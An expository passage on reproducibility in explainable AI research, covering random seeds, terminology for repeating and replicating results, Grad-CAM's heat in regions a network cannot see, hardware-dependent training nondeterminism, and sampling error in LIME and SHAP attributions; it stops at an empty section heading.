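# Reproducibility in explainable AI research: random seeds, code and data release, and results on request

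## Seeds, explanations and the meanings of reproducibility

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out why a trained model produced a particular output. Most current models are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading the weights directly. So researchers write programs that take a model and an input and return something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a list of internal features. A paper then bases a claim on what the program returned, for instance that a classifier labels a photo "cow" because of the grass behind the animal.

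Whether other people can check such a claim depends on much that the heatmap doesn't show. The claim results from a long computation, several steps of which use random numbers, and the code and data may be public, private or lost. Researchers usually call this whole problem "reproducibility", but they mean several different things by the word.

### From photographs to a claim

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, for example, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier, explained its outputs with heatmaps and then scored the heatmaps. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was a variant of VGG16, a well-known network design that passes an image through a stack of convolutional layers (banks of small pattern filters) and then through a few dense layers that turn the filter responses into a score for each class.

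Training starts from weights that the software draws at random, usually from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. The program then works through the photographs in small batches, normally in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights after each batch to lower the error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also flipped and cropped the photographs at random during training, which is called augmentation. Many training recipes add dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Chance can therefore affect a model through its initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout before anyone applies an explanation method.

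Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and the classifier gives the same image the same scores, apart from rounding differences. Some explanation methods then use random numbers, for example to choose which patches of the image to blank out before recording how the score changes. Others only do calculus on the network. Both kinds produce a heatmap, and researchers compute a number that measures how good it is. The choice of test images can also involve chance. For one of their two test sets, Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 100 of 398 animal classes at random and combined randomly chosen photographs within each class. For the other, they had an image generator make 100 pictures of the same animals. In the paper, they then generalise from those 200 pictures to how a method behaves.

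### What a seed fixes

Computers make most of their "random" numbers by plain arithmetic. A pseudo-random number generator is an algorithm that starts from some internal state and computes a sequence of numbers that looks random. The random seed is the number that sets the starting state, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Three lines of Python show it, with the values that a blog post, *Python random module* (2017), printed:

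```
random.seed(123)
random.random()   # 0.052363598850944326
random.random()   # 0.08718667752263232
```

Running the three lines again produces the same two numbers, while changing 123 to 23 produces different ones. The documentation of Python's *random* module describes its generator as "completely deterministic". If the programmer sets no seed, Python takes one from the operating system's sources of randomness or from the clock. An unseeded training run therefore starts from a different random state each time, and researchers cannot repeat it unless they saved the generator's state.

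Python's developers promise that the basic function above will keep giving the same sequence for the same seed in later versions, but they reserve the right to change most of the others, including the one that shuffles a list. A paper that reports a seed without the software version may therefore not fix the order of the data. A training script also usually contains more than one generator. The *Reproducibility* page for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch itself, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the worker processes that load the data. If a script leaves one of these unseeded, that part of the run still varies.

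Bitwise determinism, where two runs give outputs identical to the last bit, requires more than setting a seed. Even with every random number generator seeded, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or between processor types, because hardware and library versions affect the arithmetic.

A seed also selects only one of the many runs that the same recipe could have produced, and the choice of 123 is arbitrary. A different seed changes the initial weights and the data order, which produces a different trained network. That network may be about as accurate but still yield a different heatmap for the same photograph. Seed-to-seed agreement measures how similar the explanations are when only the random seed differs.

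### Attributions, features and circuits

A heatmap is one kind of attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Methods vary in how they define contribution, so two attributions can differ without a bug in either program.

Grad-CAM is one of the most popular attribution methods for images. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a way to draw a coarse map of the image regions that matter for a class. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each filter $v$ produces an activation map $B^{(v)}$, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. The heatmap is a weighted sum of those grids:

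$$\text{heatmap} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM computes the weight $\alpha_v$ from the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change with a small change at each position of the grid. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one number per filter. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The formula involves no random draws.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. The SAE has its own initial weights and data order, so a new seed can change the dictionary even when the model under study is unchanged.

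A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. They typically test this by disabling or replacing parts of the model and measuring how the behaviour changes. Researchers choose how to disable parts and what to measure, so the circuit they identify can depend on these choices as much as on any random seed.

### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

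Research on reproducibility distinguishes between repeating, reproducing and replicating a result. A team repeats a result when it reruns its own setup and gets the same result again. Another team reproduces the result if it gets it using the original artifacts, and replicates it if it gets it using artifacts it built itself. Artifacts are the code, data, trained weights, settings, logs and output files behind a paper. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines an artifact as any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated.

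These definitions follow ACM's current wording. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM announced that it had swapped its meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. Under version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a "Results Replicated" badge meant that a second team had used at least some of the authors' artifacts, which ACM would now call reproduction. Readers who see either word in an older computing paper therefore have to check which convention it follows.

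ACM's wording is one of several conventions, none of which all researchers accept. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, report Lorena Barba's finding that some authors treat the terms as interchangeable, some use them as ACM now does, and some reverse their meanings. They also cite a survey at a parallel computing conference, where only 32% of respondents thought they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

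Researchers not only swap these terms but also use them for other topics. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) used eight topics to classify 101 machine learning papers that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Of these papers, 45.5% were mainly about repeating, reproducing or replicating in the senses above. The largest single group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better. Raff and colleagues place random seeds under repeatability, specifically repeating a result while the software is still in development. They treat getting the software to run again years later as a separate problem, which they call maintainability.

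### What the second team has to work with

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, takes a different route. He draws no line between reproducing and replicating, and calls a result reproducible when independent investigators can follow the original documentation and draw the same conclusion. He then classifies attempts by the documentation they use:

| Type | Text | Code | Data |
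|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | yes | no | no |
| R2 Code | yes | yes | no |
| R3 Data | yes | no | yes |
| R4 Experiment | yes | yes | yes |

(An older scale with three steps runs in the opposite direction. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), which uses it, R1 is the case closest to rerunning the original setup. A bare "R1" in a paper is therefore ambiguous.)

Gundersen also grades how close the new result comes to the old one. An experiment that produces heatmaps is outcome reproducible if the second team gets the same heatmaps. It is analysis reproducible if the heatmaps differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and interpretation reproducible if the analysis differs too but the conclusion is the same. The grade's initial goes before the type, so OR4 means identical outcomes from the full set of artifacts, and IR1 means the same conclusion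 from the text alone.

Gundersen acknowledges a tension in this scheme. Sharing everything makes a rerun easy, but success at R1 is stronger evidence because the conclusion holds for code and data that the original team never used. He writes that an outsider's rerun of the same program on the same hardware has "little if any value", and Desai and colleagues take much the same view. This seems too harsh for explanations. A plain rerun is the easiest way to discover that a published number does not come from the published code. When an attempt from the text alone fails, the second team can rarely tell whether the claim was false or their own program differed in some detail the paper left out. With the original code, they can change one choice at a time, an advantage Gundersen accepts.

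The scale also helps in judging how much a missing seed matters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers, tried to reproduce those of types R3 and R4 for which they had the data and hardware, and logged every problem they encountered. Unspecified seeds or random number generators came up four times, and in their statistical model this problem was associated with successful attempts rather than failed ones. This is probably because a missing seed can only be noticed in shared code, and shared code helps reproduction a great deal. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a conclusion can hold without the exact random draws behind it. Most of the papers were not about explanations.

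### A repeatable heatmap that is wrong

These terms address whether repeating the same run gives the same number and whether the conclusion holds in a new run. XAI research must also ask whether the explanation is true of the model, which rerunning cannot settle. Gundersen notes that, in general, repeating an experiment strengthens trust in its result but adds no new evidence for the hypothesis behind it. Grad-CAM is a clear example.

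Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained an image classifier whose output could not be affected by the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. In the first dense layer, they permanently set to zero every weight connected to the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last activation maps. The correct class was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, against 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights. Any heat that a heatmap shows in the bottom strip can therefore be identified as an error without knowing anything else about the network.

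Grad-CAM still highlighted the area below the wall because it weights the whole activation map by the average gradient. Suppose the map has two cells, one above the wall with a gradient of 0.4 and one below with a gradient of 0, because nothing below the wall reaches the output. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get 0.2 and multiplies both cells by it. If the filter responded with 1 in the upper cell and 3 in the lower, the heatmap shows 0.2 above and 0.6 below, so the cell with no influence on the output is three times as bright as the one with influence.

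Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the effect by calculating the Euclidean norm of the heatmap inside the dead strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole heatmap. A correct method would score 0, but Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the composite photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. Heat spread evenly over the entire image would score about 49, so Grad-CAM does favour the area outside the strip, but it still puts a lot of heat inside it. Six related methods also put heat in the strip, with averages between 18.5 and 55.8.

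Fixing seeds would not correct this error. With the weights and the image held constant, Grad-CAM returns the same wrong map every time, apart from rounding, and since the code and both test sets are public, an outsider could rerun the experiment and reproduce the error. A new seed is unlikely to help either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified network with random initial weights and more than 20 filters, that the expected heat in the region the network cannot see is above zero wherever the image is not black. That expectation is an average over the random weights, so the error does not come from one unlucky draw. The proof covers only untrained networks, though, and the evidence for trained networks comes from a single masked one.

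The experiment needed the wall because nobody knows in advance which pixels have no influence on an ordinary classifier's output. Grad-CAM had passed an earlier test by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, which checks whether a heatmap changes when someone scrambles the model's weights, but that test did not expose the leak. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, which gives 0.4 and 0 in the two-cell example. It scored exactly 0 on both test sets, but on this network it blanks out the lower 61% of the image, including a broad band of pixels that do affect the output.

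## One seeded image classifier trained on different machines

Grad-CAM involves no randomness, so anyone who downloads the trained weights can reproduce the published heatmap, apart from rounding differences. Someone with only the code and training images must first retrain the network, and will get the same heatmap if training produces the same weights. Researchers usually fix the random seed in the hope that it will. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) tested how well this works by training the same seeded classifier on several computers.

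Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, who both work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, used TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks. Its developers warn users to rely on approximate accuracy, not on the exact bits of a result. The two researchers could find no reports on whether a change in those bits can alter a network's classification or its explanation.

### A cat-or-dog network on two machines

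Their first network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It has 991,041 adjustable weights, with five convolutional layers, four pooling layers that shrink the image, and a single output between 0 and 1. They trained it on 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and kept another 1,000 photographs for validation.

To seed the classifier, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich set the random number generators of Python, NumPy and TensorFlow to 1001, then gave separate seeds to the random flips, rotations and zooms and to the dropout layer. They also set three environment variables before the program started. One fixes how Python hashes text, which otherwise changes each time the program starts. The other two make TensorFlow and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, use only operations that return the same result every time.

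With all this in place, repeating a run on the same machine gave exactly the same final weights and accuracy, but these differed between machines. The table compares a machine that trained on a graphics processor (GPU) with one that used only its ordinary processor (CPU), after 90 epochs (passes through the training images).

| | NVIDIA Titan RTX (GPU) | AMD EPYC, 32 cores (CPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.849 | 0.836 |
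| First weight in the final layer | 0.020 | −0.137 |
| Photograph of a chow-chow dog | "Chow", 88% | "Cat", 76% |

The accuracies differ by only 13 images in 1,000, but changing the machine lowered the network's score for "dog" on the same photograph from 88% to 24%. The network has only two classes, so its 76% for "cat" means 24% for "dog". The Grad-CAM maps also differed.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich call the two sets of weights completely different and conclude that each machine led the network to a different optimum. But in the 3-by-3 filter they show from the first layer, all nine weights have the same sign on both machines, and none differs by more than 0.03. The weights they show from the final layer look unrelated. The two runs probably began from the same initial weights and drifted apart, more so in the later layers. In *OPEN-1B*, a project to train a language model that outsiders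 can check step by step, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe another way a seed can fail. CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each come with their own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on each.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich show the maps for only one photograph, compare them by eye, and describe both of their networks as unoptimised prototypes. Their claim that a model that isn't reproducible necessarily has explanations that aren't reproducible doesn't follow, because two networks with different weights can still produce nearly the same heatmap. How often they do needs to be measured. The experiment does show that even when a careful team publishes its code and every seed, an outsider who runs the code correctly on another computer can get the opposite label.

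### The price of determinism on a larger design

The second network, a small version of François Chollet's image network Xception, had 44 layers and 718,849 trainable weights. For this network, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich also had to set a separate seed for the starting weights of each convolutional layer.

On a single CPU the network then gave identical results every time, but results could still differ between CPUs. After 100 epochs, the network trained on the 32-core machine labelled the chow-chow correctly, while the one trained on an 8-core AMD Ryzen labelled it a cat with 100% confidence. In their conclusion, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich limit their claim of reproducible training to similar CPUs, meaning AMD's Zen family with the same number of cores. The core count probably matters because a program divides its sums among the available cores. Similarly, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior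 in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Intel's mathematics library oneMKL returns identical bits only while the program file, the processor instruction set and the number of threads stay fixed.

No combination of settings made the small Xception's results repeatable on a GPU. To make them repeatable, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich had to replace its separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels, with ordinary ones. They also had to remove the additions that carry a layer's input past the layer. They admit that the resulting network has little in common with the original. This is a poor solution for anyone who wants to explain a particular model, because the repeatable explanation is of a different one.

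Determinism also slowed training. On the 32-core machine, an epoch took about 330 seconds with a single thread, which does the work in one fixed order, and about 52 seconds with many. Over 100 epochs, that is about nine hours against an hour and a half. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich list both figures as running times of the deterministic code, so using a single thread seems to have been unnecessary here. It was harder to avoid giving up the GPU, a Titan RTX on which the unmodified, non-deterministic network took only 18 seconds per epoch.

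### Ready-trained networks

Before training their own networks, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran two that had already been trained on ImageNet, Inception V3, with about 24 million weights, and the full-size Xception, with about 23 million. These agreed across all the machines. For a picture of a spaniel and a kitten, Inception V3 gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.56762594 on the EPYC processor and 0.56761914 on the Titan GPU. The 17 classes that Leventi-Peetz and Östreich list came in the same order on both. With the weights held constant, changing the hardware altered the scores only after about the fourth decimal, so the flipped label in the cat-or-dog experiment must have come from training.

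Stable heatmaps did not always make sense. Inception V3's heatmaps for "toy poodle" and "Persian cat" both stabilized on the same pair of paws. When Leventi-Peetz and Östreich removed the paws from the picture, "Persian cat" rose from 16th place to second. They write that its probability went from 0.5% to 30%, but the score in their table is 0.030, or 3%. Readers can catch the slip because the paper includes the raw scores. Xception's heatmaps for the same pictures highlighted the animal's head both with and without the paws.

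### Why the order of addition matters

Both effects, the tiny difference in the ready-trained networks and the large one after training, start with how computers add. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits plus an exponent. That is enough to represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. Around 100,000,000 the available numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the result depends on the grouping:

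$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

The errors are normally far smaller than this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) takes eight numbers that cancel to zero and adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, at higher precision. This produces 102 different totals, all within about $8 \times 10^{-17}$ of zero. A neural network does such sums constantly, since each unit adds up its weighted inputs and each training update adds up the contributions of a whole batch of photographs.

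Suppose a GPU has to add 100 numbers held on 100 cores. One method, which programmers call an atomic add, lets each core add its number to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, so the same program on the same machine can return different bits each time. Another method divides the numbers into five groups of 20, adds up each group, and combines the five subtotals in a fixed order. This still produces rounding errors, but they are the same on every run. Deterministic modes rely on methods like the second.

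Each machine may add numbers in a fixed order, but that order can differ between machines, which is why the cat-or-dog network could repeat its results exactly on each computer and still differ between them. A processor with fewer cores, for example, may divide the sum into different groups. Donaghy and colleagues describe another difference, in how programs perform the common calculation $a \times b + c$. Some compiled programs use one instruction that rounds once, while others use two instructions that round twice, and the results can differ in the last digit. *Verde* (2025), which describes a system for verifying machine learning computations, reports that changing the arrangement of the numbers in memory can change the order of operations even on a single device.

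For each new size of convolution, cuDNN can also time several algorithms and use the fastest. PyTorch's developers warn that noise in the timing may change the choice between runs, even on one machine. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used a similar search to select settings for nine sizes of matrix multiplication on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search selected the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine sizes, and repeating it on one GPU changed the selection for one size.

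They also sent identical inputs through NVIDIA's multiplication library on the three GPUs. The three outputs were never all bit-for-bit identical in any of the seven test cases. When two GPUs' outputs differed, between 88% and 99% of the numbers were different, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Differences of this sort leave the score for "cocker spaniel" at 0.5676 on both machines.

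### How training magnifies a rounding error

During training, however, each result feeds into the next step. A slightly different sum gives a slightly different gradient, which changes the weights a little and therefore every later gradient. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested how small a disturbance is enough to change the result. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with everything deterministic. Then they trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows (in their example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313).

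After one epoch the accuracies of the two networks were 0.18 percentage points apart, after two epochs 2.33, and after three epochs 10.42. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, at 90.0% against 90.12%. The networks had become about equally good but were no longer the same network. Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit change 100 times, with a different weight each time, and compared the results with 100 runs for each of the usual sources of chance:

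| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| cuDNN's non-deterministic operations only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All the usual sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The rows are nearly identical, and the last shows that the effects are not additive. Even a tiny change to a run produces a different network, and a larger change doesn't make the network much more different. It is therefore not unusual for a photograph's predicted class to change when the classifier is trained on another machine. On CIFAR-10 this happens to about one test image in ten. On ImageNet, Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network 20 times, and a one-bit change led pairs of networks to disagree on about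 one image in five.

However, the one-bit change did not alter a single test prediction in linear models, which have no hidden layers. Instability appeared as soon as Summers and Dinneen added one hidden layer. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as the usual sources of randomness combined. Keeping everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 epochs helped little, as the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when training was random from the start.

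Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much test accuracy varies when researchers set the seeds but don't make the GPU's arithmetic deterministic. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. They did this 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.020 with the same seeds. Fully deterministic runs with the same seeds would have given zero.

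Morin and Willetts divide one standard deviation by the other and conclude that nearly 74% of the standard deviation comes from the GPU. This overstates what the ratio means. If the effects of the seed and the GPU were independent and additive, their variances would add, and the GPU's share of the variance would be 0.739 squared, about 55%. Summers and Dinneen's table suggests that the effects aren't additive, in which case the variation can't be divided into shares. With 50 runs per group, each standard deviation is also uncertain by about 10%. The spread of two percentage points is roughly ten times what Summers and Dinneen found for a smaller network on the same photographs, and neither paper explains the gap. The safer conclusion is that fixing the seed alone removed only a small part of the variation.

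Summers and Dinneen also tried to make results vary less between runs, which may be more useful than forcing every run to match. When they averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, two such averages disagreed on only 2.9% of test images, but this required ten times as much training. They reduced disagreement to 4.6% without extra training by averaging several snapshots from a single training run and showing the network flipped and cropped copies of each test image. They measured only predictions, so it is unclear whether heatmaps would also become more consistent.

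### What deterministic modes promise in 2026

All three experiments date from before 2025. The libraries have changed since then, but their main guarantee has not. TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism* makes an operation return exactly the same outputs for the same inputs, but only on the same hardware. As of May 2026, PyTorch's developers don't promise identical results across types of machine either, so someone who repeated the German experiment today with standard tools should still expect different networks.

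PyTorch's strict mode replaces non-deterministic operations with deterministic versions. If no such version exists, it stops with an error, so researchers know that their run would not have been repeatable. A softer setting only prints a warning and leaves some non-deterministic operations running. A team that sees the warning and carries on may wrongly believe that its run is deterministic.

One of the operations affected is attention, which is central to most current language models and many image models. PyTorch has four implementations of it, and the three fast ones are non-deterministic by default in the backward pass, which computes gradients. Some attribution methods use the same gradients, so their scores for a fixed model could vary slightly from run to run even if the method makes no random draws. The differences should stay small because no training follows to magnify them.

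Making training deterministic on a single machine slows it moderately. Turning off cuDNN's non-deterministic operations slowed Summers and Dinneen's training by about 15%. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch's general switch slows training by 20–30% and describes a faster alternative. The researchers rewrote the one operation that caused non-determinism in their baseline network, which added only about 1%. In tests on medical images, they also trained models twice on the same hardware and compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from all the weights. Changing a single bit of the weights changes the hash, so publishing the hashes is an easy way to show that two models are identical.

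Recording version numbers is not enough to freeze the software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes programs that are shipped without finished machine code, so the GPU's driver finishes compiling them when they load. A driver update can then change the bits of a result even if the program itself hasn't changed.

### Identical training on different hardware

Two projects from 2026 make training match across different hardware, which the standard libraries do not offer. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters using their own library of operations. The library adds numbers in one fixed order on every device and always does multiplication and addition as two separate steps. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on every device, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. It also computes each random number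 directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers don't depend on how a machine divides up the work.

The training data also had to arrive in the same order whether training ran on a cluster or a single computer, so the project defines one master sequence and each machine takes its part. Outsiders can replay any training step on an ordinary CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and check that they get the published result. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that exactness across such different machines makes training take 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training in a 16-bit format.

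Rhyner and colleagues take a different approach and avoid rounding in the sums. As in the example with 100,000,000, the order of addition matters only because the computer rounds along the way. If every partial sum fits into the available 24 binary digits, every order gives the same answer. They train with a 4-bit number format whose products are coarse enough that 99.2% of the matrix multiplication results in their test need no rounding. The program uses little computation to check which results are safe from rounding, and it computes the others exactly by a slower method.

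With this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-for-bit identical results. On the AMD hardware, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in the same format without the guarantee, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller inputs. The run was short, but it's still a demanding test, because a one-bit difference grew quickly in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

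So results no longer have to differ between types of hardware. They still normally do in XAI research, because both projects depend on specially written operations and deal with language models. Neither project examined explanations.

### Language models that answer differently

The pretrained classifiers in the German study agreed across machines because they processed each photograph only once. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and all the text after it may change.

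Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model always chose the most probable token, so there was no random sampling for a seed to control, but it still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

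Language models that are only answering questions can give different answers because servers process requests in batches, and the software divides its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Horace He, who wrote the piece with colleagues at the lab, shows that a popular explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for these models because their calculations normally involve no atomic adds. When the lab installed operations that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new operations, instead of 26.

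*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which controls random sampling, from deterministic operations and independence from batch size, which control the arithmetic. Differences in arithmetic can have a large effect on published scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again without random sampling. For one model trained to reason at length, the standard deviation of accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems was 9.15 percentage points in a 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit one. With so few problems, each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

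Differences between machines can also come from the prompt. While comparing GPUs, Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard prompt contains the current date, so tests that ran past midnight were comparing different prompts. This alone produced apparent disagreement between GPUs of up to 37.6%, and fixing the seed would not have prevented it. Anyone who wants to explain why a language model wrote a certain sentence should save the sentence and the full prompt, because a second team may never get the model to write it again.

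### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repeatability helps most when something has gone wrong. PyTorch's developers recommend determinism for debugging and regression testing (checking that a change to the software hasn't altered results it shouldn't affect). If a run is exactly repeatable and one edit changes the heatmap, the edit caused the change. Rhyner and colleagues point out that without determinism, it is hard to tell a programming error from ordinary variation. Testers then have to accept any result within a tolerance, and an incorrect program may pass.

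An exact rerun can also confirm a logged run, as with the published steps of Gensyn's model. If the original team has saved a hash of its weights, an outsider with a matching machine can show that the released network came from the released code and data. This check would not work for the cat-or-dog network on a different machine, because even the correct code gives different weights there.

The table shows what each level of control guarantees. The last row keeps the deterministic operations because a frozen environment alone is not enough. Morin and Willetts got varying results even with the software, GPU type and seeds held constant.

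| Level of control | What stays the same | What can still change | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | The random draws, with the same software and type of processor | Weights, labels and heatmaps, even on one machine | Repeating a data split or a set of initial weights |
| Seed and deterministic operations | Weights and heatmaps to the last bit, on one machine with unchanged software | All results after a change of processor, core count, driver or library version | Debugging, regression tests |
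| Seed, deterministic operations, and frozen software and hardware | Weights and heatmaps to the last bit, on any matching machine and at a later date | Results on other hardware or with another seed | Checking a logged run, tracing why a second team's result differs |

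## Attribution methods that use random numbers

Explanations of the same trained network can change from run to run because many attribution methods use random numbers. This variation is sampling error, like the error in an opinion poll, so researchers can estimate its size and reduce it by drawing more samples.

### Where the random numbers come in

A plain gradient heatmap shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the class score. Neither this method nor Grad-CAM requires random numbers. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, call such methods exact, a term that describes the calculation, not whether the heatmap is right.

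For ordinary classifiers, plain gradient heatmaps look noisy. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the image $x$, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each, and averages the gradients of the class score $f$:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon_n)$$

LIME needs no access to the network's weights. It divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out a random selection of them and records the class score. After many trials, it fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which patches were visible, with trials that resemble the original photograph counting for more. The regression coefficients are the attributions. With 50 superpixels there are $2^{50}$ possible selections, about a quadrillion, so LIME samples a tiny fraction of them, and the seed determines which. For data in a table, LIME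 randomly alters the values in the columns instead of greying out patches.

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. Suppose a program reveals the features one at a time, and fills in those it hasn't yet revealed with values from a background dataset, usually some rows of the training data. A feature's contribution is the change in output when its real value replaces the filled-in one. That change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

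$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}) - v(S_{\pi,j})\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S_{\pi,j}$ is the set of features that come before feature $j$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have their real values. Sixteen features already have about 21 trillion orders. Permutation sampling therefore draws $m$ orders at random and averages the contributions $\Delta_{j,i}$ that it observes:

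$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_{j,i}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_j$ measures how much the feature's contribution varies from one order to another, and the program can estimate it from the same $m$ draws. Using four times as many orders halves the standard error. The same formula holds for each pixel of a SmoothGrad map, with $N$ in place of $m$.

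KernelSHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, draws coalitions (sets of features that keep their real values) and finds the scores by weighted regression. Its standard error has no formula as short as the one for permutation sampling, but it falls at about the same rate as more samples are drawn, as does LIME's. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling often have a second random step, the choice of background rows. Drawing more feature orders or coalitions does not reduce the error from that choice.

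### Two features in the wrong order

Suppose two features have true Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.25, each draw has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the program draws 100 orders per feature. Each estimate then has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, which equals the gap between the true values. If the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2} \approx 0.071$. The program ranks the features in the wrong order when the estimated difference is below zero, which is $0.05/0.071 \approx 0.71$ standard errors below the true difference. If the estimated difference is normally distributed, this happens with about 24% of seeds.

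To bring this down to 5%, the true gap has to equal 1.645 standard errors of the difference:

$$m = 2\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 541$$

A gap half as wide would need four times as many samples, about 2,160.

Fixing the seed at 123 would give the same ranking every time, but the standard error would still be 0.05. If 123 is one of the 24% of seeds that give the wrong ranking, everyone who reruns the published code will get the same wrong ranking and may take the agreement as confirmation. Only a different seed or a larger sample can expose the error.

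Assuming that the errors in the features' estimates are independent slightly understates how often features are ranked wrongly. Programs often score all the features from the same random orders, and with a fixed background the contributions within each order always add up to the same total, so if one feature's estimate is too high, the others tend to be too low. In a model with only two features, the errors are exact opposites, and the share of wrong rankings rises from 24% to 31%.

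### Heatmaps for 1,735 photographs

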